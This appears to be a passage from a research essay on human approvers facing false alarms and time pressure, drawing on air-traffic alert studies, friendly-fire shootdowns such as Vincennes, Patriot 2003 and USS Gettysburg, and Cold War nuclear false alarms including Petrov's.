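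Controllers could do this because they had the radar picture in front of them. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) also found that they had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The alert was a backup to their own judgment. When the geometry of a conflict was hard to visualize, they depended more on the system to warn them but complied with its warnings less. An enemy staging a case at the gate would look for situations where the officer can't easily see what is happening.

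The controllers also had a fair proportion of true alerts to keep them attentive. False alerts can be much more common. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of such alerts at the American centers handling traffic between airports were a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 alerts in a West African system over 11 months were false. An officer at a quiet hospital would be in a position more like that of the West African controllers, so the reassuring result from controllers with 45 percent false alerts may not apply to her.

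People can also stop responding to alarms that are accurate. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that few Ukrainian civilians now respond to the air raid alerts that Shahed swarms set off. The drones are real, but on most nights they hit somewhere else.

### Making the important case rare

Even people who are trying hard to find something miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. The last column below gives the calculated number of tools a person would miss in 1,000 pictures.

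| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed | Missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The total number of misses falls as tools become rarer, so a supervisor who counted only the total would think the searchers were improving. But an attacker who sends one case cares about the middle column, and his chance of success has quadrupled.

Later experiments disagree about how much of this comes from failing to see the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. People had got into a rhythm of answering "no" and noticed the tool a moment too late. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also let people correct themselves but used harder pictures that resembled luggage, and people still missed many rare targets. At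 the gate, being able to take back a refusal would let the officer correct a slip of the finger if the van was still far enough away, but the officer couldn't take back an approval once the gun had fired.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, tested whether email attacks succeed more often when they are rare. Their participants did a simulated office job handling 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Each person saw only three attacks at that rate, so the result is more informative about the average participant than about any individual. Sawyer and Hancock concluded that as automatic filters remove more of the attacks, people get worse at catching those that remain. They also considered that an attacker could create this condition on purpose.

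The officer is more likely to misjudge whichever kind of request is rare. When nearly every request is false, the likely mistake is refusing the one prompted by a real bomber. An enemy can create this condition by flooding the officer with false requests, since 99 staged ones make a single real attack a 1 percent event. To make false requests rare, so that the officer wrongly approves one, the enemy would have to mount enough real attacks to keep the officer approving sound requests for weeks. He would not need to do this if a very accurate guard system in a dangerous place were already producing mostly sound requests.

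### What each method costs

The figures for money come from different years and sources, and are rough.

| Method | Cost to the attacker | Cost to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy drone | $2,000–3,000 | About $2,300 for an interceptor drone, up to $360,000 in shells, or about $4 million for a Patriot missile |
| False alerts to an intrusion detector | Almost nothing per alert | An analyst's time for each alert |
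| Login prompts | A stolen password | An account if a user approves, or a number to type at each login |
| Repeated exercises | Calling up and supplying his own troops | $10 million per mobilization by Sadat's account, or the risk of surprise |
| Keeping attacks rare | Waiting | Regular tests with realistic cases |

The decoy price is Frontliner's figure for one common model, and the Patriot price comes from Sandboxx's *Russian suicide drone attacks increase by 303% in a year*. The $360,000 comes from a bad case in Euromaidan Press, where a gun crew fires 40 shells costing $9,000 each at one drone and misses. Those shells cost at least 120 times as much as a decoy. A defender who uses a $2,300 interceptor drone instead spends about as much as the attacker.

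Flooding doesn't always cost the defender more. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* judged that Ukraine had kept a favorable cost ratio while Russia often lost more than 75 percent of its drones. But Ukraine also used up expensive Western interceptors that it could not quickly replace. A defender can spend less than the attacker and still run out of something it needs at the decisive moment. At the gate, the scarce resource is the officer's attention, which money measures poorly. A driver who speeds up and turns away takes up a minute of his own time and a minute of hers, but the enemy can hire drivers more quickly than the hospital can train officers. By the earlier queue calculation, the enemy can make most of her answers too late by sending slightly less than one car a minute.

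Most of these methods make a defender overlook or dismiss something, which would suit the bomber. Only the login prompt cases show people approving requests under a deliberate flood. For lethal decisions, there seems to be no published case of an enemy deliberately rushing or flooding a human approver to obtain a wrongful approval. This absence is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because armed forces keep most records of their engagements secret, and a successful attempt would look like an officer's mistake in the log.

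## Why have air-defense crews fired on friendly and civilian aircraft?

The nearest published evidence comes from accidents. Since 1988, American air-defense crews have shot down an Iranian airliner and several jets from their own side, and official inquiries have reconstructed what the crews saw and how long they had to decide. The crews also had real attacks to worry about, and they wrongly approved firing, which is the mistake an enemy hopes to cause by sending a family to the hospital gate.

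Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, so they leave out crews who had just as little time and either held their fire or were right to fire. They can help explain individual shots, but they don't show how often haste leads to a bad one.

### USS Vincennes, July 3, 1988

The American cruiser USS Vincennes had a combat system called Aegis, which tracks many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew. On the morning of July 3, the ship was inside Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, fighting Iranian gunboats. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters, and flew toward the battle. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

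Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) opens with a review of his findings by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The report and later research show that much of the information available to the ship's captain, Will Rogers, was wrong or misleading.

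| What Rogers had to go on | What investigators found afterward |
|---|---|
| A crewman had identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter from its transponder code | The airliner did not send that code |
| It was 3 to 4 miles off the center of the air route | The route was 20 miles wide |
| It matched no scheduled airline departure | It was running 27 minutes late |
| It did not answer repeated radio warnings | The warnings went out on distress frequencies |
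| It was descending toward the ship | It was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when he fired |

A transponder is a radio device that answers an electronic query with a code. The crewman had aimed his query at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the aircraft. If he did not move it, the military code may have come from another plane near Bandar Abbas. The radio warnings were also a poor test, because the crew did not try the air traffic control frequencies an airline pilot was most likely to answer, according to the fact-checking site Snopes.

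Crowe estimated that Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the aircraft, which was closing at five to six miles a minute. Rogers wanted to fire before it came much closer than ten miles, to leave room for a second shot and keep the ship out of range of the Maverick missiles that an Iranian fighter might carry. The altitude reports reaching him were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. From there, it would reach the ten-mile mark in 50 to 60 seconds. During that time, the crew's tactical information coordinator reported that it was losing altitude. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report.

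He also had good reason to fear wrongly holding his fire. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the crew had not fired back. Revised rules then made clear to American commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably and that none of the errors was critical. He argued that a fighter could disguise itself by switching off its transponder or flying along an air route, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked from nine miles away. This is persuasive for each error separately, but Rogers received several at once. An aircraft that is climbing inside an air route and sending no military code looks much more like an airliner than any one of those facts would suggest.

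Crowe had also publicly misdescribed the event he was reviewing. He first said that the plane was diving, was outside its usual route and was flying at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty's report contradicted all three claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Why did the crew report a descent?

The Aegis tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily, but five people, each at a separate console, remembered it descending. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) compares explanations for this discrepancy without choosing between them.

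In his report, Fogarty blamed stress and expectation. He suggested that the coordinator, expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which he called "scenario fulfillment". Five psychologists, relying on the official reports, later gave Congress a similar explanation on behalf of the American Psychological Association.

But a Navy psychiatrist and a psychologist who had spent three days with the crew thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all misread their displays in the same way. Their words come from Rogers's memoir, and he had an interest in clearing his crew. Their reasoning also depends on the five having formed their impressions separately, and Crowe noted that it wasn't clear whether they had. If one person called out a descent and the others heard it, their agreement would add little to that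 person's report.

Kristen Ann Dotterway, an Air Force captain, proposed a different explanation in a 1992 thesis. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number. The Vincennes had first labeled the airliner 4474, while another American ship, USS Sides, had labeled it 4131. Aegis matched both tracks to the same aircraft and kept 4131. It then gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack plane that was descending to land on a carrier. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked for the altitude of 4474 would then have gotten the A-6's altitude.

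By this account, the crew read their screens correctly, but the readings were for the wrong aircraft. That explains why several people saw the same thing, which is harder to explain by stress. A careful officer who asked for a second reading would also have been misled, because that reading would have come from the A-6 too. But the account is a reconstruction made four years later with Rogers's help, and Roberts thinks the truth may never be certain.

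The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that the trouble began long before the battle, when contractors designed the software. They used a waterfall process, in which the Navy set out its requirements at the start and its sailors could try the system only near the end, when changes were expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. Crews therefore had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper during a fight.

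Some of Ding's evidence predates the shooting, so hindsight can't have shaped it. Government auditors who gathered their evidence between September 1987 and March 1988 found that the tests of Aegis were unrealistic because the threats came from a predictable area and crews could tell one was coming when other aircraft left the range. Jaffe's story is weaker evidence because he told it long afterward and because a manager can reject a good idea under any method of development. Still, Crowe himself recommended investigating a display that would show "ascending" or "descending".

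Whether that display would have saved Flight 655 depends on why the crew got the altitude wrong. Ding says someone may have misread the falling distance to the aircraft as a falling altitude, and an arrow pointing up would probably have exposed the mistake. But if Dotterway is right, the arrow beside 4474 would have pointed down, because the A-6 was descending. The crew would then have needed another feature on Ding's list, an alert whenever the computer gives a track a new number.

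### Patriot, March and April 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. That mode was based on the logic of Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify. Early studies, to which Hawley contributed, advised against using the automatic mode for ordinary air defense. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step, so crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley thinks the Army's satisfaction with the results made it complacent.

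On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it heading for the battery. The crew checked it with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The British Ministry of Defence inquiry, quoted by Ding, found that the crew had "about one minute" to decide whether to fire.

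The same inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on general types of threat rather than on recognizing false alarms. The battery was also short of communications equipment, which limited what the crew could learn about other aircraft in the area. If the crew had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, according to the inquiry.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it, without hurting anyone. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

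After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a chance to review each shot before it was fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. About a week later, interference between radars operating close together caused Patriot to display a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot.

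The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The new procedure was meant to require approval, but it had no separate step for giving it. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator made a similar mistake when they approved a change without noticing that the automation would do more than they had asked. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board already knew the outcome.

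Hawley counts two fratricides in 11 engagements, or 18 percent. Ding counts three incidents in 12, or 25 percent, by including the F-16, which Patriot never fired at. With so few engagements, the true rate is very uncertain. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for Hawley's count is about 2 to 52 percent.

The 18 percent is the share of Patriot's engagements that hit friendly aircraft, not the chance that Patriot would fire at a friendly aircraft flying past. That share depends on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriot had engaged 98 real missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up 2 percent of its engagements. A hospital that faced few real attacks could have a similarly alarming percentage after a single wrongful approval.

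Hawley's main conclusion from his years with Patriot is that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The crew can stop a shot, but they don't know enough about how the system makes decisions, or when it fails, to recognize which shots to stop. By that standard, approval by the crew that shot down the Tornado was little more than a formality. The inquiry's finding about their training supports his conclusion, though one crew can't prove a general rule.

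Better training might have led the crew to treat the missing IFF reply from the Tornado with more suspicion, but it would not have produced a reply. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's IFF had performed poorly in the war. Exercises had already exposed the problem, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. A review of Patriot operators' alertness also warned against putting too much blame on them.

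### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of December 21, the carrier's jets attacked the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Houthis struck back with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Navy shoots down its own fighter jet amid fresh airstrikes* reports that American forces shot down several drones and a cruise missile. When the crew saw unidentified aircraft approaching some hours later, they had reason to fear another cruise missile.

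The aircraft were F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. Several things that should have identified them had failed.

- The cruiser's IFF system was malfunctioning. A new shift had just taken over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship, and its members did not know about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025).
- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening.
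- A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had reduced their radar coverage until shortly before the shooting. A radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar.
- People aboard the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles. The commanding officer decided to fire.

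Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the sequence of events from the Navy's investigation. The cruiser launched two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The first destroyed a Super Hornet after its two crew members ejected. At 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed that an object others had called a cruise missile appeared on a display as a friendly aircraft. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The second missile came about a minute after the first and passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The crew tracked a third jet but did not fire at it.

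Calls to cease fire were not heard or not followed, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. For almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the strike group, did not order a hold on firing.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: a "lack of integrated training opportunities", a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" and a "lack of cohesion" in the strike group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and stepping in if necessary, when a colleague seems to be making a mistake.

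The investigation called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). It also criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology.

The cruiser Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. Nobody from the Gettysburg had helped plan that night's strikes, and members of the watch did not understand when or by what route the jets would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Someone who knew the schedule would have had a reason to doubt what the screen showed without relying on any of the failed equipment.

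The hidden IFF fault did particular damage because it changed what silence meant. Suppose that a working system gets a reply from 95 percent of friendly aircraft and from no enemy missiles. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friend:

*1.00 ÷ 0.05 = 20*

If the system has failed and gets no replies from anyone, silence is equally likely from friendly and hostile aircraft, and the ratio is 1. These figures are invented, but a crew that didn't know about the fault would have treated worthless evidence as strong evidence. An attacker can cause this error by breaking or jamming the IFF system without the crew noticing, and doesn't need to hack it.

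### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

Friendly fire has brought down several more American jets during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Three F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March. On December 4, an F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after its pilot ejected safely. According to US Central Command's preliminary assessment, the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces.

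Central Command has not finished investigating the F-16 crash, and it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Iran's military said that another F-16 shot it down by mistake, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*, but the American statement does not give the type of aircraft. It is also unknown what the other crew saw, how long they had, or whether a computer had proposed the target.

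IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who gave one possible reason for such mistakes before Central Command announced its finding. The official said that escorting ships means flying close to incoming drones and missiles, where it is "hard to tell what's what", and that near misses with friendly fire are common. The remark describes the work in general and gives little information about this case. The 2026 losses show that such mistakes still happen, but they can't yet help separate haste from the other causes.

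### How much of this was haste?

The four earlier shootings each had several causes, and the causes overlap.

| Aircraft | Haste | Wrong machine output | Poor training | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Less than 5 minutes, and 20 to 30 seconds after the report of a descent | Possibly a reused track number | Disputed | No reply by radio, no display of climb or descent |
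| Tornado | About one minute | A jet shown as a missile | Little practice with false alarms | No IFF reply, poor communications |
| F/A-18C | Some pressure | A missile that did not exist | The director did not know or forgot what "ready" would do | Whether the track was real |
| Super Hornets | About a minute between missiles | Friendly jets shown as "unknown" | Too little time with the strike group | The IFF fault and the plan for the jets' return |

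One way to test the role of haste is to ask whether the crew would still have fired with a few more minutes and everything else unchanged.

The crew that shot down the Tornado might well not have fired if they had taken more time. The British inquiry thought the jet would probably have stopped looking like a missile if they had waited. Haste explains more of this case than of any other discussed here.

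Even here, the crew thought they had only one minute because Patriot had misidentified a Tornado returning home as a missile about to hit them. None of the aircraft in the table was attacking, so every crew could safely have waited as long as they liked. They believed they couldn't because they had misidentified what was coming. An enemy who can make a van look like a bomb therefore also creates time pressure, because the officer believes it is about to explode.

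Extra time would have helped with only some of the errors in the Flight 655 shootdown. The crew could have used it to try another radio frequency or query the transponder again. But they already had minutes to challenge the F-14 label, which had been in place since shortly after takeoff, and only one officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. The report of a descent came so late that Rogers had little chance to check it, and if the track numbers had changed, the obvious check would have given the same wrong answer.

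The five-minute figure is also misleading because Rogers was short of attention more than time. Stanton and Baber's slowest total for handling an alarm was 90 seconds, so by that measure he had time to spare. But he was also directing a gun battle at high speed with one of his guns out of action, while keeping track of a helicopter, an Iranian patrol plane and two other American ships. A designer who gives the hospital officer ten minutes should check what else she will be doing in that time.

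A few more minutes would probably not have saved the F/A-18C unless someone had used them to find out that the missile track was false. The procedure already included a pause, but the director ended it unintentionally because he had forgotten the mode and did not know that his order would fire the weapon. He might have remembered if he had been calmer, but he could have made the same mistake without being rushed.

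Navy investigators largely ruled out haste as the cause in the **Super Hornet** case. They found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Hawley's complaint about hindsight applies here too, since the clues are easier to see for investigators who know that the aircraft were friendly. Still, much of the information the watch lacked had been available for hours. Before any target appeared, the outgoing shift could have told the new one about the IFF fault, and someone could have checked which aircraft were still in the air.

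The second missile is a better example of time pressure. Investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped it. He would have had about a minute. In that time, someone had to connect a radio call and a friendly symbol on one display with a launch on another ship, then get an order to a crew who believed they were under attack. A minute is short enough to excuse a slow reaction, but it doesn't explain why the order to hold fire took almost five minutes, with a third friendly jet still on the cruiser's screens.

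## When has a person stopped a false alarm from leading to an attack?

Officers in nuclear warning centers have received false warnings much more alarming than anything on the Gettysburg's screens, and none of those warnings led to an attack. These cases are the best evidence for keeping a person in the decision. The American cases are well documented because officials explained them to President Carter at the time, and the government has since declassified much of what they wrote. The account of the famous Soviet case comes mainly from one officer's recollections.

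These officers judged whether an alarm was real, but they could not launch a missile. People above them would have had to decide on any response, whereas the officer at the hospital gate has nobody above her to catch a mistake.

### November 9, 1979

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, was testing software on the same computers that displayed live warnings. On November 9, a simulated Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles appeared on the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, and in the Pentagon's command center.

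Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained what happened next in a memo to Carter, which Odom forwarded with a cover note (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The NORAD staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, so they began the alert procedures. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data straight from the sensors, and within 60 seconds officers there noticed that it did not match the display. The display showed over 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The satellites that detect the heat of a launch had not picked up anything either.

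The duty officer at the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, an emergency call one level below the one that brings in the president. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, its members concluded that the threat was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting up to NORAD's formal assessment. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

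Brown told Carter that the system had let human judgment override a computer mistake. He was defending his own department, but the timings support his claim. The officers overrode the mistake without knowing its cause. Four months later NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure or determine whether a person or a computer had caused it.

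### June 1980

The next failures looked less like a real attack, but the first took longer to resolve. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), run by arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructed the events of June 3 from declassified papers and a Senate report.

| Minutes after the first warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200 |
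| 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a routine conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
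| 32 | The conference ends |

A faulty 46-cent chip had put 2s into a message that should have contained only zeros. At one point, a display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed. NORAD's screens received their data by another route and never showed a missile. At the other centers, the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the false counts. Brown wrote in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the missing readings had made duty officers suspect a false alarm from the start.

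Several people used their authority to limit the response. According to a White House fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser sent to Brown (Brzezinski, 1980), SAC's commander ordered the bomber crews to shut down their engines but stay aboard. A senior watch officer stopped the president's command plane after it had taxied into position for takeoff, but the Pacific Command's equivalent took off.

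On June 6 the fault came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD rejected the warning in under four minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes, until the false numbers stopped.

Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see that the sensors showed no attack, yet they still followed the checklist in response to a number on a screen. According to the Senate report, the duty officer seemed to have raised the level of the June 3 conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but Podvig finds this explanation too generous. His criticism is fair about delay, but SAC took these precautions deliberately, even when it knew the data was ambiguous, and it could reverse all of them.

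A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records that SAC also changed its rule afterward, so that its forces would not raise their alert until NORAD expressed confidence in a warning or data arrived directly from the sensors.

The details of the best-known story from these years are less certain. In a 1996 memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates recounted that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 incoming missiles. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but he asked for confirmation before calling Carter. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to wake Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

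Gates heard this account from Brzezinski and placed it in November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates the call to June 3, 1980. The hour of the call and the jump in numbers fit June better, but the exercise tape that Gates blames fits November, so he may have merged two events. If the account is broadly right, the check worked, with a minute to spare, because Brzezinski had chosen to wait for a second source.

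### What Petrov did

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes tense relations with the West at the time, as the United States prepared to put new missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more.

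Petrov checked for visual confirmation of a launch, decided that the alarm was false, and reported this to the command center above him, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Petrov later said his main reason was that the United States would have opened a war with a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar showed nothing, but it could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later, so it was of little use for a quick first judgment.

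The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) accepts Petrov's account of that night but not the popular conclusion that he prevented a nuclear war. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, so Petrov could not have suppressed it. At least three command centers stood above his, ending with the General Staff. If all of them had believed the alarm, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which connects the circuits that carry a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

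Soviet planners could wait because they had designed their forces to absorb a first strike. Podvig cites a Soviet estimate that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive one, which would still be enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

This account also has gaps. Podvig describes the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as virtually nonexistent, and one semi-official history places the alarm in July. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack, and he didn't know either. The evidence does support the claim that he correctly contradicted a computer whose designers took pride in leaving people out of the assessment.

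### What made refusal possible

| | November 1979 | June 3, 1980 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source outside the fault | Satellites and radars | Satellites, radars and NORAD's own screens | A visual check, and later ground radar |
| Time taken | 6 to 8 minutes | 32 minutes | Probably a few minutes |
| Reason for doubt | A surprise attack outside a crisis seemed remote | Counts jumped and differed between centers | Only five missiles, and new satellites |
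| Who could wait | Duty officers, then the president | Duty officers, SAC's commander, then the president | Three higher command centers, then the leadership |
| Cost of waiting | Reduced by getting the command plane airborne | Reduced by readying the bombers | Low, since a launch would wait for explosions |

The American officers learned something from sensors that detected nothing because, unlike the Gettysburg's crew, they knew whether their equipment was working. Petrov's second source was weaker, since the visual check seems to have relied on the same satellites, so he had to depend more on his own sense of what an attack would look like. Bellotti (2021), in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, warns that automating simple work takes away the practice through which people develop such judgment.

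The American officers had plenty of practice recognizing normal alerts, because they handled several a day. According to the Senate report, missile warnings led to 1,500 to 2,000 routine conferences a year, fewer than 100 of which concerned a possible threat to North America.

Officers had less time to assess a warning than the 32 minutes of June 3 suggest. Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the Soviet Union, but radar gave only three to seven minutes for those launched from submarines near the American coast. Faster computers may not give officers more time. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that an AI system could detect a launch sooner, but officers would then need extra time to check its answer, particularly if they couldn't see how the system had reached it.

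The danger of waiting depended on policy as much as on technology. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching missiles while an attack was still under way. Under such a plan, each minute spent checking a warning risks losing the missiles before they can be launched.

### Playing the president

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of a peace research institute in Hamburg built a virtual reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, to test what people do when they feel that pressure. The player becomes the US president, hears an alarm and goes to a secure room, where a clock counts down from 15 minutes. In *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, D'Agostino (2022) recounts that a voice from Strategic Command warns the player about failing to decide in time. Riles explains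 that waiting would mean losing American land-based missiles to the incoming strike. The mildest attack plan on the desk would kill at least five million people, according to The Guardian's *'15 minutes to save the world'*.

Between September and December 2021, Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. In a qualitative summary for Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they write that the results call into question whether any president would decide as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes. They have deposited transcripts of the sessions and the interviews that followed (Weiner and Kütt, 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*).

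The share of players who launch in a simulation like this depends partly on which options they are shown. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose not to launch when that option is listed, but most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) argues more broadly that small cues in how a choice is presented can sway leaders as well as shoppers. A screen at the gate that offered "fire now" and "fire at 50 meters", with refusal hidden in a submenu, could likewise make people more likely to fire.

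A simulation can't reproduce the knowledge that millions of people will really die, which might make a president more cautious or more frightened. The participants were also students and policy staff, not presidents. The project studied which retaliatory options people consider valid and what information and advice matter to them, not whether they can tell a false alarm from a real one. The duty officers of 1979 and 1980 were trying to determine whether there was an attack, while a president who has received a warning is more likely to be deciding how to respond.

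### Would these checks survive an enemy?

The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were malfunctions, and no one had designed them to withstand checking. The November 1979 alarm came closest, because it showed a scenario written to resemble a Soviet attack, but the attack appeared only on the screens. To make a false attack convincing, an enemy would also have to deceive or disable the satellites and several radars at once, which is very hard. Other parts of the task would be easier. Petrov famously doubted the 1983 alarm because it showed only five missiles, so an enemy would know to show more. An enemy could also wait for a crisis, when an attack would seem more plausible.

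The 1980 Senate report raised the concern that an adversary might feed "stray and erroneous data" into the system to confuse everyone. Podvig notes that training officers to expect this could distort their judgment. An officer who suspects sabotage behind every odd reading might dismiss a real attack. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from having that effect.

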